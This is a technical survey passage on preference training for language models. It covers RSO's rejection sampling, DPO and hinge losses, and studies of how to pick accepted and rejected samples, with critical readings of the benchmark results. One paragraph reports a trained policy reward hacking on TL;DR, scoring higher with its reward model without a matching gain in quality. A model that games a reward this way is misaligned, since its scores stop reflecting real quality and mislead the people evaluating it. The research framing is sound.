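For each candidate, the program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if $u$ is below its acceptance probability. The chance that the model generates $y$ and the rule then accepts it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times that probability, which equals $\hat\pi(y\mid x)/M$. Since $M$ is the same for every response, the accepted responses follow $\hat\pi$.

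Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$. With this value, the best candidate always passes, one with a reward 1 lower passes 13.5% of the time, and one with a reward 2 lower passes 1.8% of the time. If these three kinds of candidate were equally common, 38% of candidates would pass. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that with unlimited candidates, the expected acceptance rate is the average of $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\beta)$ over responses from the starting model.

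As $\beta$ approaches infinity, every candidate passes and RSO trains on ordinary samples from the starting model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring candidate passes. The program then removes it from the pool, finds the new maximum and repeats, so 8 rounds select the top 8 of the 64. Most researchers working on language models call this top-$k$ selection rejection sampling. The more a developer trusts the reward model, the lower they can set $\beta$.

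The program recomputes the maximum this way at every value of $\beta$, which guarantees at least one acceptance per round but makes the sampler approximate. Suppose one of 64 candidates has a reward 2 higher than the others, which all tie. With $\beta = 0.5$, the target distribution restricted to these candidates gives the best one a probability of 46%, so eight independent draws would include it between three and four times on average. RSO takes it once, after which the other 63 tie for the maximum and all qualify, so the best candidate makes up one eighth of the selection.

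The candidate pool introduces two further approximations. First, it holds only 64 candidates, so a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing, however good it is. Second, the derivation assumes samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the developers generated the candidates at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The accepted responses therefore lean further towards the model's usual output than $\hat\pi$ does.

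### Both members of a pair passed the sampler

RSO discards the 56 candidates that are not selected and does not use them as negative examples. Both responses in each pair come from the 8 accepted candidates, and the loser is the one the reward model ranks lower. The loser may still be better than almost everything the starting model writes. Because acceptance is random, RSO sometimes accepts a mediocre candidate or rejects a fairly good one.

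The effect of training on a response depends on which other responses it is paired with. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats each response as having its own parameter and shows that a DPO step makes a good response more likely if the current model underestimates its average chance of winning against the responses it is paired with in the data. Training starts with a predicted chance of 50% for every pair. A response with reward 1 would win 73% of comparisons against responses with reward 0, so DPO would at first make it more likely. It would win only 27% against responses with reward 2, and DPO would then at first make it less likely. Selecting strong candidates therefore means that some responses that would have won their comparisons lose them instead.

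### The logistic loss and the hinge loss

For the final step Liu and colleagues tried DPO's logistic loss and the hinge loss from SLiC, which stands for sequence likelihood calibration. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had applied SLiC to human feedback and found that it clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning for summarization and competed with PPO, while being simpler to run. In RSO's notation the hinge loss is

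$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1-\gamma\,[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big)\Big]$$

The hinge loss falls linearly as the log-probability of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one. It reaches zero when the difference is $1/\gamma$, and pairs at or beyond this margin have no effect on training. The logistic loss flattens gradually and never reaches zero. Liu and colleagues likened the logistic loss to logistic regression and the hinge loss to a support vector machine, a classifier whose training is unaffected by examples it already gets right by a sufficient margin.

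The original hinge loss does not use the reference policy. A normalized version replaces each log-probability with $h_\theta$, the change in log-probability relative to the reference policy, as DPO does. SLiC also added a term for imitating a reference text. Liu and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 500, found that the win rate stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%, and dropped the term.

DPO uses one parameter, $\beta$, for both the KL penalty and the slope of the loss. RSO uses two, with $\beta = 0.5$ in the sampler and $\gamma = 0.05$ in the loss. This weakens the claim that the pairs come from the policy being estimated. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimizing the logistic loss with $\gamma = 0.05$ gives the optimal policy for a KL penalty of 0.05, which concentrates far more on high rewards than the policy that generated the pairs.

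### What the experiments found

The main experiments trained T5-large, with 770 million parameters, on two tasks. In Reddit TL;DR the model summarizes forum posts, and in AnthropicHH it replies helpfully in a dialogue. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, compared each output with the dataset's reference text. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. Its results for the three contrastive methods all use the logistic loss.

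| Method | Training data | TL;DR | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST, one round | samples scoring above 0.7 | 34.4 | 15.6 |
| RAFT | the best sample per prompt | 53.8 | 25.0 |
| DPO | human-labelled pairs | 67.7 | 24.0 |
| DPO loss | pairs from the starting model | 69.0 | 39.6 |
| RSO | pairs from the estimated optimal policy | 71.9 | 41.0 |

RAFT and the fourth method both train on the starting model's own samples and use the same reward model. Contrasting the samples in pairs beat imitating the best one by about 15 points on each task, which is direct evidence that the lower-scored samples were useful, at least for a single round of training.

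RSO's acceptance rule added 2.8 points over ordinary sampling on TL;DR, but only 1.4 on AnthropicHH. RSO beat DPO trained on human pairs by 17 points on AnthropicHH, and the other 15.6 points came from switching to the model's own samples. That switch also replaced human labels with the reward model's, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the source of the responses alone.

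With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the acceptance rule raised the win rate from 85.7% to 86.0% on TL;DR and from 66.8% to 70.3% on AnthropicHH. Liu and colleagues also tested transfer by training on news articles with a reward model trained only on Reddit summaries. DPO on the Reddit pairs won 37.4% of comparisons, training on ordinary samples won 38.6%, and RSO won 39.7%.

Human raters supported RSO more strongly. They saw three outputs for the same input, one from each way of building pairs, and chose the best. Three people judged each case, and the majority decided. With the logistic loss, the shares were:

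| Source of pairs | TL;DR | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled dataset | 21% | 15% |
| Starting model | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 48% | 31% |

On TL;DR, the automatic judge, PaLM 2-L, rated ordinary samples slightly above human pairs, but human raters chose them half as often as the human pairs and gave them a lower average quality score (3.74 out of 5, against 3.84). Sampling from the model was therefore not a clear improvement on that task until the acceptance rule improved the samples.

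RSO starts with 64 candidates, while the method with ordinary samples uses 8, so Liu and colleagues also tested ways of using all 64. Joining them into 32 pairs gave a win rate of 68.8%, hardly better than 4 pairs from 8 samples. A knockout tournament, in which winners meet other winners until one response is left, makes 63 pairs and gives the high-scoring responses more comparisons. Its win rate was 71.1%, against 71.9% for RSO with 4 pairs. That difference is small, given that the paper reports both 69.0% and 68.5% for what appears to be the same model trained on ordinary samples. The tournament also keeps the weak candidates as first-round losers, so these results do not show that discarding them is necessary.

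The best $\beta$ among 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 was 0.5, so a soft preference for high scores beat strict top-$k$ selection. That test measured win rate with the same reward model that had labelled the pairs. The model also scored the candidates and was used to choose the checkpoint to evaluate, so its errors could affect every stage. The scores are also very sensitive to small changes in win probability near 100%. Two candidates that beat the baseline with probabilities of 99.5% and 99% differ by 0.7 in reward, which at $\beta = 0.5$ cuts the second one's chance of acceptance to 25%.

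On TL;DR, the unnormalized hinge loss showed signs of reward hacking, which means gaining a high score from a reward model without a matching gain in quality. The policy trained with this loss on RSO pairs won 93.4% of comparisons according to the reward model, compared with 92.4% for the logistic loss, but only 69.3% according to PaLM 2-L, compared with 71.9%. A separate reward model, meant as an independent check, also scored the hinge loss higher, which may be because it was trained on the same human data. The normalized hinge loss performed about as well as the logistic loss.

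Liu and colleagues put sampling and ranking at less than 10% of RSO's total training time. For each prompt, RSO generates 64 responses, then makes 63 comparisons to score them and 4 more to label the pairs. Each comparison produces a single token, and the work can run in parallel over the whole dataset before training begins.

### Maximum likelihood does not require these pairs

The results can be good even if the argument for the method is wrong, and the argument has a gap. Suppose a sampler $\mu$ draws two responses and a judge labels them. The log-likelihood of the labelled pair is

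$$\log\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x) + \log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

If the sampler stays fixed during fitting, the first term does not contain the parameters being fitted. Fitting the loss is a regression problem, since it estimates how the chance of winning depends on the two responses, and regression does not require inputs from a special distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that their preference equation does not depend on how the two responses were produced.

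The choice of preference pairs matters because data are limited, some good responses never appear, and a policy may be unable to represent the true reward. With unlimited data, full coverage of the possible responses and a correct model, human pairs, ordinary samples and RSO pairs would all lead to the same policy.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, analysed how limits on what a model can represent affect DPO. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so most reward functions correspond to no policy it can express. DPO then finds the closest reward function that the model can express. Closeness is measured by how accurately the function predicts which response wins each comparison, weighted by how often that comparison appears in the data. These frequencies matter only when no perfect fit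 exists, because they then determine which errors remain.

Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The policy can't make the first response more likely relative to the third without making the second, which is the best, less likely. If most of the data compare the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ and so lowers the probability of the best response. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$, starting from equal probabilities and assuming unlimited data.

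| Pairs in the data | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Only the first against the third | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| Pairs drawn from the optimal policy | 0.52 | 1.22 |

Here, sampling from the optimal policy does help, because it puts the best response into most of the comparisons. The advantage comes from choosing where a limited model should be accurate. This is a weaker claim than the one about maximum likelihood, and another choice of pairs could work better for a different model.

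The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when people want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which raising one response's share of the sampled text from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, and more data would not remove the effect. RSO takes its labels from one reward model, but that model learned from many people's comparisons and may combine them just as badly.

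### Which pairs teach the most?

Other theoretical work assumes that the model is correct and examines which pairs lead it to the right answer with the least data or the fewest steps. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives how much a human comparison narrows the estimate. The information in a pair with reward gap $\Delta$ is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' gradients. The first factor is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. The most informative pairs are therefore similar in quality but different in content.

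RSO tends to produce pairs of similar quality because candidates far below the best are rarely accepted, but it does nothing to make their content different. The formula also assumes that labels come from people whose choices follow the true reward. A reward model that is right about 70% of the time overall is probably less reliable when both responses are good, so RSO may concentrate its comparisons on the pairs it labels least accurately.

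Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the speed of training. They gave each response its own parameter and assumed exact gradients. Let $\delta$ be the error in a pair's implied reward gap. The pair's contribution to the gradient is roughly $\sigma'(\Delta)\,\delta$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. This slope is small for large gaps, so errors in those pairs shrink slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to $1/\sigma'(\Delta)$ cancels the effect, and

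$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\Delta)} = 2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta}$$

The constant 2 corresponds to pairs drawn uniformly from all responses. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one response drawn with weight $e^{r}$ and the other with weight $e^{-r}$, which pairs a likely winner with a likely loser. With uniform sampling alone, the error after $T$ steps is at most $0.588^T$, or 0.07 after five. With the mixture, it is at most $0.5^{2^T-1}$, which is below one billionth after five. A practical version that replaces the unknown reward with the policy's own estimate converges almost as fast in theory.

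Neither part of this mixture resembles two draws from the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues nevertheless found a partial justification for RSO. They proved that a policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most the average of $\delta$ over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Accuracy on responses near the optimum therefore matters most, and they offered this as an alternative explanation of RSO's success. But only one response in each of these pairs comes from the optimal policy. At the start of training, the other is an ordinary sample from the starting model, and RSO's sampler usually rejects such samples.

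Both groups built similar samplers from their analyses. Some pairs come from the current policy alone. In the rest, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a version pulled back towards it. Shi and colleagues trained for three rounds on two datasets and used the reward model that supplied the labels to measure how often each model beat the reference model. On Safe-RLHF, the win rate was 73.3% with pairs from the reference model, 78.3% with pairs from the current policy and 80.7% with the mixed sampler. On Iterative-Prompt, the rates were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%, with the last two too close to distinguish given the variation between runs. As in the AnthropicHH results for RSO, most of the gain came from using the model's own recent output.

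Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF prompts, using a strong reward model in place of human judges. In the second round of training, their sampler reached a reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0 from the reference. Sampling from the current policy gave a lower reward, −10.16, at a higher divergence, 35.2. Choosing the best and worst of eight samples according to the policy's own implied reward gave −10.13 at 32.4. Neither group included RSO among its baselines, so these experiments don't directly test the theoretical case for preferring these samplers to RSO.

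Pan and colleagues gave a simpler reason why RSO might work. They found that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the preferred responses. Performance changed little when they varied only the dispreferred responses, but it rose consistently when they improved the preferred ones, even if the quality gap within each pair stayed the same. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise attributes faster learning to frequent high-quality responses, which strengthen the gradient signal. RSO's acceptance rule improves both responses in a pair, so we can't tell from its experiments whether the better dispreferred responses contributed anything.

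### Repeating the procedure

Liu and colleagues ran RSO once and suggested that developers could repeat it. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when each round's policy supplies the next round's samples. Most of their analysis concerns IPO, the contrastive loss related to DPO, but they derived similar results for DPO.

For a single round, their theory partly supports RSO. If one response beats every other in direct comparison, no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will give it the highest probability for every possible set of preferences. A distribution adapted to the preferences can do so, and their proof uses one that favours the better responses. However, when the preferences form a consistent ranking, shifting the samples towards the top can widen the gaps between the policy's probabilities and make its responses less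 varied.

The concentration can build up over many rounds. If each new policy also becomes the next reference, entropy falls to zero under a strict version of such a ranking. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, although the policy can still come close if the updates are large and most samples come from the current model. If preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the policy may oscillate instead. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns in simulations with 4,924 consistent and 118 cyclic sets of preferences, built from human ratings of four responses per prompt. Smaller updates, a larger share of samples from a fixed source and a stronger tie to the original reference made the process more stable.

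## Which rejected sample should be set against which accepted one?

Sixteen scored responses to one prompt can form 120 pairs, and a developer has to decide which to train on. RSO draws a few strong candidates at random and pairs them. Most other methods apply a simpler rule directly to the scores.

Suppose five responses have rewards of 3.0, 2.4, 1.1, 0.9 and −2.0. Best-against-worst pairing makes one pair, 3.0 and −2.0. Best-against-random pairing sets 3.0 against any one of the other four. Threshold pairing keeps every pair whose rewards differ by more than a set amount. With a threshold of 1.73, it keeps six of the ten possible pairs. Near-miss pairing uses a rejected response that is almost good enough, such as the one with a reward of 2.4, or a wrong solution that reads like a right one.

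Reward models are most likely to misorder responses of similar quality. Suppose true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two responses whose scores differ by 0.5 are then in the right order 60% of the time, compared with 84% for a difference of 2 and 98% for 4. Pairs with a wide score gap therefore have reliable labels, but the policy may separate a good answer from a terrible one by some crude feature, and DPO gives a pair little weight once the policy ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Pairs with a narrow gap contain distinctions the policy has yet to learn, but more of their labels are wrong.

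### Every pair above a reward gap

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, proposed the threshold rule. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model, scored them, and kept the pair $(i, j)$ if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad r_i - r_j > \tau \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature that rescales the rewards. At $\tau = 1$, the required reward gap is 1.39 for $\eta = 0.80$, 1.73 for $\eta = 0.85$ and 2.20 for $\eta = 0.90$. If the reward model follows the Bradley–Terry model, the left-hand side at $\tau = 1$ is its estimate of the probability that response $i$ is better, so $\eta = 0.85$ keeps the pairs for which that estimate exceeds 85%.

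The rule also affects how often each response appears. In the five-response example, at $\eta = 0.85$, the response scoring −2.0 loses four of the six pairs, while the one scoring 1.1 wins one and loses one. At $\eta = 0.90$, only four pairs remain, and the response scoring −2.0 loses all of them. The number of pairs also varies by prompt. It is zero when all responses score alike and can reach dozens when scores are widely spread.

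Khaki and colleagues started from a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on human-written conversations and used 10,300 prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, with answers scored from 1 to 10. They also used 300 questions from AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's answer beats that of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Examples or pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
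|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Imitating the best response | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2 |
| DPO, human-labelled pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3 |
| PPO | – | 5.22 | 69.2 |
| DPO, best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0 |
| DPO, best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5 |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.90$ | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.85$ | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| RS-DPO, $\eta = 0.80$ | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |

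Filtering alone did not improve the model, but pairing the same best responses with the worst ones added 12 points on AlpacaEval. The differences between pairing rules are much less certain. The AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about 2.5 points, so best against worst and RS-DPO at $\eta = 0.85$ are indistinguishable. RS-DPO also trained on three times as many pairs. When Khaki and colleagues cut the $\eta = 0.90$ set to 10,300 pairs, the model scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, only 0.03 above best against worst.

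Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.8 at $\eta = 0.85$ requires a gap of 1.39, the same as $\eta = 0.80$ at $\tau = 1$. The two settings selected 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, and these sets must be nearly identical if both were drawn from the same responses. The resulting models still differed by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval, scoring 77.3% and 79.7%.

A threshold that worked well on one dataset worked poorly on another. On WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, loosening $\eta$ from 0.85 to 0.80 cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%, while on HH-RLHF the same change with the same reward model had raised it by 5.5 points. With a weaker reward model, trained only on WebGPT comparisons, the win rate went from 72.3% to 72.9%. Khaki and colleagues attributed the drop to the lower quality of the extra pairs and to a dataset so large that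 training did not converge. The stronger model spreads its scores more widely, so 70,510 pairs passed the threshold at $\eta = 0.80$, compared with 29,698 for the weaker one. But the HH-RLHF run improved with nearly as many pairs, so their number alone can't explain the drop. Every run lasted four epochs, so a looser threshold also meant more training steps, and the experiments do not separate the effect of the threshold from that of the extra steps.

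### The worst sample is not the best loser

Pairing the best sample with the worst gives a more extreme contrast as the number of samples grows. If rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of 5 samples lies on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 400 about 3. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that going from 5 samples to 400 did not help. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of varied instructions, and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. With best-against-worst pairs, the win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

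Xiao and colleagues then varied the winner and the loser separately. For each prompt they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards (here $\sigma$ is not the logistic function). They picked the responses whose rewards were closest to $\mu - 2\sigma$, $\mu - \sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu + \sigma$ and $\mu + 2\sigma$, as well as those with the lowest and highest rewards. They tested the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions on four models, with 200 samples per prompt. The table shows the length-controlled win rates from a follow-up on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples.

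| Loser | Winner: highest | Winner: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

Xiao and colleagues concluded that taking the loser at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is crucial, but the table supports a weaker claim. With the highest-reward response as winner, any loser from $\mu - 2\sigma$ up to the mean worked about equally well. Results were poor only when the loser came from either end of the reward range. With a loser at $\mu + 2\sigma$, the training loss hardly fell, which suggests that the labels contained no consistent pattern for the policy to learn.

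Xiao and colleagues use saturation to explain why the lowest-reward response makes a poor rejected sample. They argue that the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ rewards grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and that the logistic loss is flat at large gaps, so the policy overfits to outliers. But DPO's loss depends on a different gap, between the policy's log-probabilities for the two responses relative to the reference model, and this gap starts at zero for every pair, whatever the reward model's scores.

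Another comparison in the table counts against this explanation. If the highest and lowest of 400 responses lie about $3\sigma$ from the mean, then pairing the highest with $\mu - 2\sigma$ and pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with the lowest both give a gap of about $5\sigma$. The first pairing gave 49.1% and the second 39.4%. The choice of winner made little difference when the loser was at $\mu - 2\sigma$, so using the lowest response as the loser probably caused the worse result. The worst of 400 responses may be abnormal, for example broken or repetitive text, and learning to avoid it would do little to improve ordinary answers.

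Xiao and colleagues derived a practical rule that takes the lowest-reward of 5 random samples as the loser and the highest-reward of all $n$ as the winner. With this rule, performance rose in all four models as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. They describe the lowest of 5 as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but on average it is closer to $\mu - \sigma$, which is just as good according to the table. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gaining about 4 points over ordinary best-against-worst pairing took 80 times as many samples.

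### Does the winner matter more than the loser?

Pan and colleagues found that the preferred responses matter most. They tested both sides of the pair using five responses to each prompt. The responses came from several models, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts. Before training, this model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

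| Pairs that vary the loser | Win rate (%) | Pairs that vary the winner | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 36.5 | Best against worst | 36.5 |
| Best against low | 34.5 | High against worst | 30.9 |
| Best against medium | 34.2 | Medium against worst | 26.7 |
| Best against high | 33.6 | Low against worst | 25.8 |

Changing the accepted sample moved the result by 11 points, compared with 3 for changing the rejected sample. In another test, Pan and colleagues kept the accepted samples the same and swapped the rejected ones so that the average reward gap shrank from 3.54 to 1.92. The win rate fell by only 1.4 points.

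Their theory assumes that winners and losers are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. If a kind of response is very rare among winners, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is small whether that kind is common or very common among losers. For example, if winners are almost never gibberish, it makes little difference whether 5% or 20% of losers are.

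Pan and colleagues also considered pairing fixed, high-quality winners with fresh samples from the current policy. In that case, DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a KL penalty. This follows from the score identity, because lowering the probability of unselected samples has almost no effect on average as long as all pairs have similar weights. In their experiment, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8%. But nobody had rejected these losers for being bad, so the result does not show that samples rejected for poor quality are useless.

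With the accepted sample fixed, changing the rejected one changed the win rate by 3 points in Pan and colleagues' study and by 21 in Xiao and colleagues' study. Both studies found that the exact position of the rejected sample mattered little in the middle of the range. Pan and colleagues had only five responses per prompt, so they could not test the worst of 400 samples or rejected samples from the top few percent of a model's output.

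Pan and colleagues also took their winners from other models, some of them probably stronger than the one in training, so the model could learn a lot by imitating them. A model has less to learn from imitating its own best samples, and in the RSO experiments, contrasting winners with losers clearly beat imitation. The source of the losers also mattered. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% on-policy data, with rejected responses from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than from any change in the loser's rank.

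### Choosing losers by the policy's own probabilities

A reward model estimates how bad a response is, but not how far the policy overrates it. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed MC-PO, which uses the current policy to pick the loser. Each prompt comes with a winner $y_0$ and $M$ inferior candidates. During training, MC-PO draws a loser from these candidates with probability proportional to $e^{s_\theta(y)}$, where $s_\theta(y) = \beta h_\theta(y)$ is DPO's implied reward.

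Suppose three candidates have implied rewards of 1, 0 and −1. MC-PO picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the winner's implied reward is 0, DPO gives the three pairs weights of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so MC-PO most often picks the pairs that produce the largest updates. At the start of training, every implied reward is zero, so the choice is uniform. As training proceeds, MC-PO more often picks responses that training has mistakenly made more likely, whatever their reward scores.

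The argument for this rule treats preference training as maximum-likelihood estimation. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the candidates come from, and define a model $p_\theta(y) = \mu(y)\,e^{s_\theta(y)}/Z_\theta$. Fitting it to the winners means minimizing $-s_\theta(y_0) + \log Z_\theta$. The gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta s_\theta$ under $p_\theta$, which is too expensive to compute exactly. Contrastive divergence, an older technique for models with this problem, estimates it from a few samples. If the winner and the $M$ losers stand in for all possible responses, the loss becomes

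$$-\log\frac{e^{s_\theta(y_0)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{M} e^{s_\theta(y_i)}}$$

With $M = 1$ this is exactly the DPO loss. A rejected response serves as a sample for estimating the normalizing constant. The estimate is better when the samples come from $p_\theta$, which favours responses with high implied rewards. The derivation starts from winners drawn from the optimal policy, but in practice Chen and colleagues used the top-ranked response as the winner.

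They compared MC-PO with DPO using a randomly chosen loser. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Model | Source of candidates | Random loser | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | various other models | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | various other models | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | its own samples | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |

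The gains exceed the spread of the random-loser runs only in the last row, though MC-PO's results varied much less. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, MC-PO gained 10.7, 3.5 and 0.8 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model's own samples were too alike for the choice to matter much. Always taking the candidate with the lowest implied reward gave poor and erratic results. Removing the second- and third-ranked responses from the pool also made MC-PO worse, so in this setting the model improved when the losers were better.

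With Llama-3.1-8B, going from one rejected sample to three raised the win rate from 35.8% to 37.4% when MC-PO selected them, but only from 33.7% to 34.4% when they were chosen at random. Pairing the accepted sample with every candidate gave 34.2% and took four times as long to train.

A rejected sample that resembles the accepted one only in wording is useless or harmful. Chen and colleagues copied each accepted sample, swapped two tokens in the copy, and added it to the candidates. Training with only these copies as rejected samples reduced the win rate to 1.1%. With the copies in the pool, MC-PO outperformed random selection, 29.0% to 23.6%, but scored 7 points lower than it did without them.

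### Plausible wrong answers

The strongest evidence for near misses comes from tasks where the label doesn't depend on a reward model. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) used ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. They trained two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) on Mistral-7B, one to imitate right answers and the other to imitate wrong ones. At test time, they scored each option by its log-likelihood under the first adapter minus its log-likelihood under the second, and chose the option with the highest score.

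Accuracy was 60% for the original model, 66% after fine-tuning on right answers and 81% with both adapters. Most of the improvement, nearly 15 points, came as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 128. Hamdan and Yuret concluded that so few wrong answers could not have taught the model much science and had instead brought out knowledge it already had.

They then varied the kind of wrong answer. One kind was a near miss, a wrong option from the same question, such as "salt water" for "Which substance is a compound?" The others were a wrong answer to a different science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements", and unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano". Near misses worked best, although even unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%. Training on right answers had hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, and the second adapter corrected this.

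Both adapters in these experiments learn by imitation, without a negative gradient, and the subtraction happens only when scoring the options. The method cannot easily generate text. The wrong options in training also resemble those in the test, so the second adapter may partly have learned how wrong options are usually written.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, applied the idea to written mathematical solutions. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to produce convincing wrong solutions, using reinforcement learning with this reward:

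- −1 for a badly formatted response, so that the generator can't fail simply by leaving out the answer;
- $\lambda_c c$ for a well-formatted response with the right answer, where $c$ is a language model's rating of the reasoning;
- $1 + \lambda_r q + \lambda_c c$ for a well-formatted response with a wrong answer, where $q$ is the score from a separate reward model.

The coefficients $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ set the weight of each rating. In one example, the reward model scored a generated wrong solution at 3.34, the correct solution at 3.21 and an ordinary wrong sample at −3.13. The ordinary wrong samples mostly had logical errors, while the generated ones tended to use a false fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument.

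Di and colleagues used DPO to further train models that had already gone through reinforcement learning (RL), with the models' own correct solutions as winners. The table gives the plain mean of seven benchmark scores. The paper's averages are lower because it divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Model | After RL | Ordinary wrong samples | Generator trained with a language-model judge | Full method |
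|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Ordinary rejected samples made all three models worse. Plausible ones improved them by 0.3 to 0.6 points, well below the 2.03% claimed in the abstract. On the 7-billion-parameter model, gains on ARC and a competition-mathematics test outweighed losses on three other benchmarks. The two kinds of sample also differed in source, since the plausible ones came from a separate model and the ordinary ones from rejection sampling. A second generator, which used a language model to judge quality, did not beat the RL model on any of the three, so a separate source was not enough by itself.

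### How the source of the labels affects the choice

The closer two samples score under a learned reward model, the less certain it is which one is better. For conversation and open-ended instructions, the results therefore favour a clear gap. Pairing a good winner with a loser somewhat below average works well, while pairing near-ties at the top of the range works badly. The right threshold $\eta$ depends on how widely the reward model spreads its scores, so a developer can't reuse a value from one reward model with another.

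When a checker labels the samples, the labels are still as reliable as the checker, even if a wrong solution looks almost as good as a right one. This makes near misses more attractive in mathematics and multiple-choice tests, although the gains in written mathematics have so far been small for the extra training that a separate generator requires.

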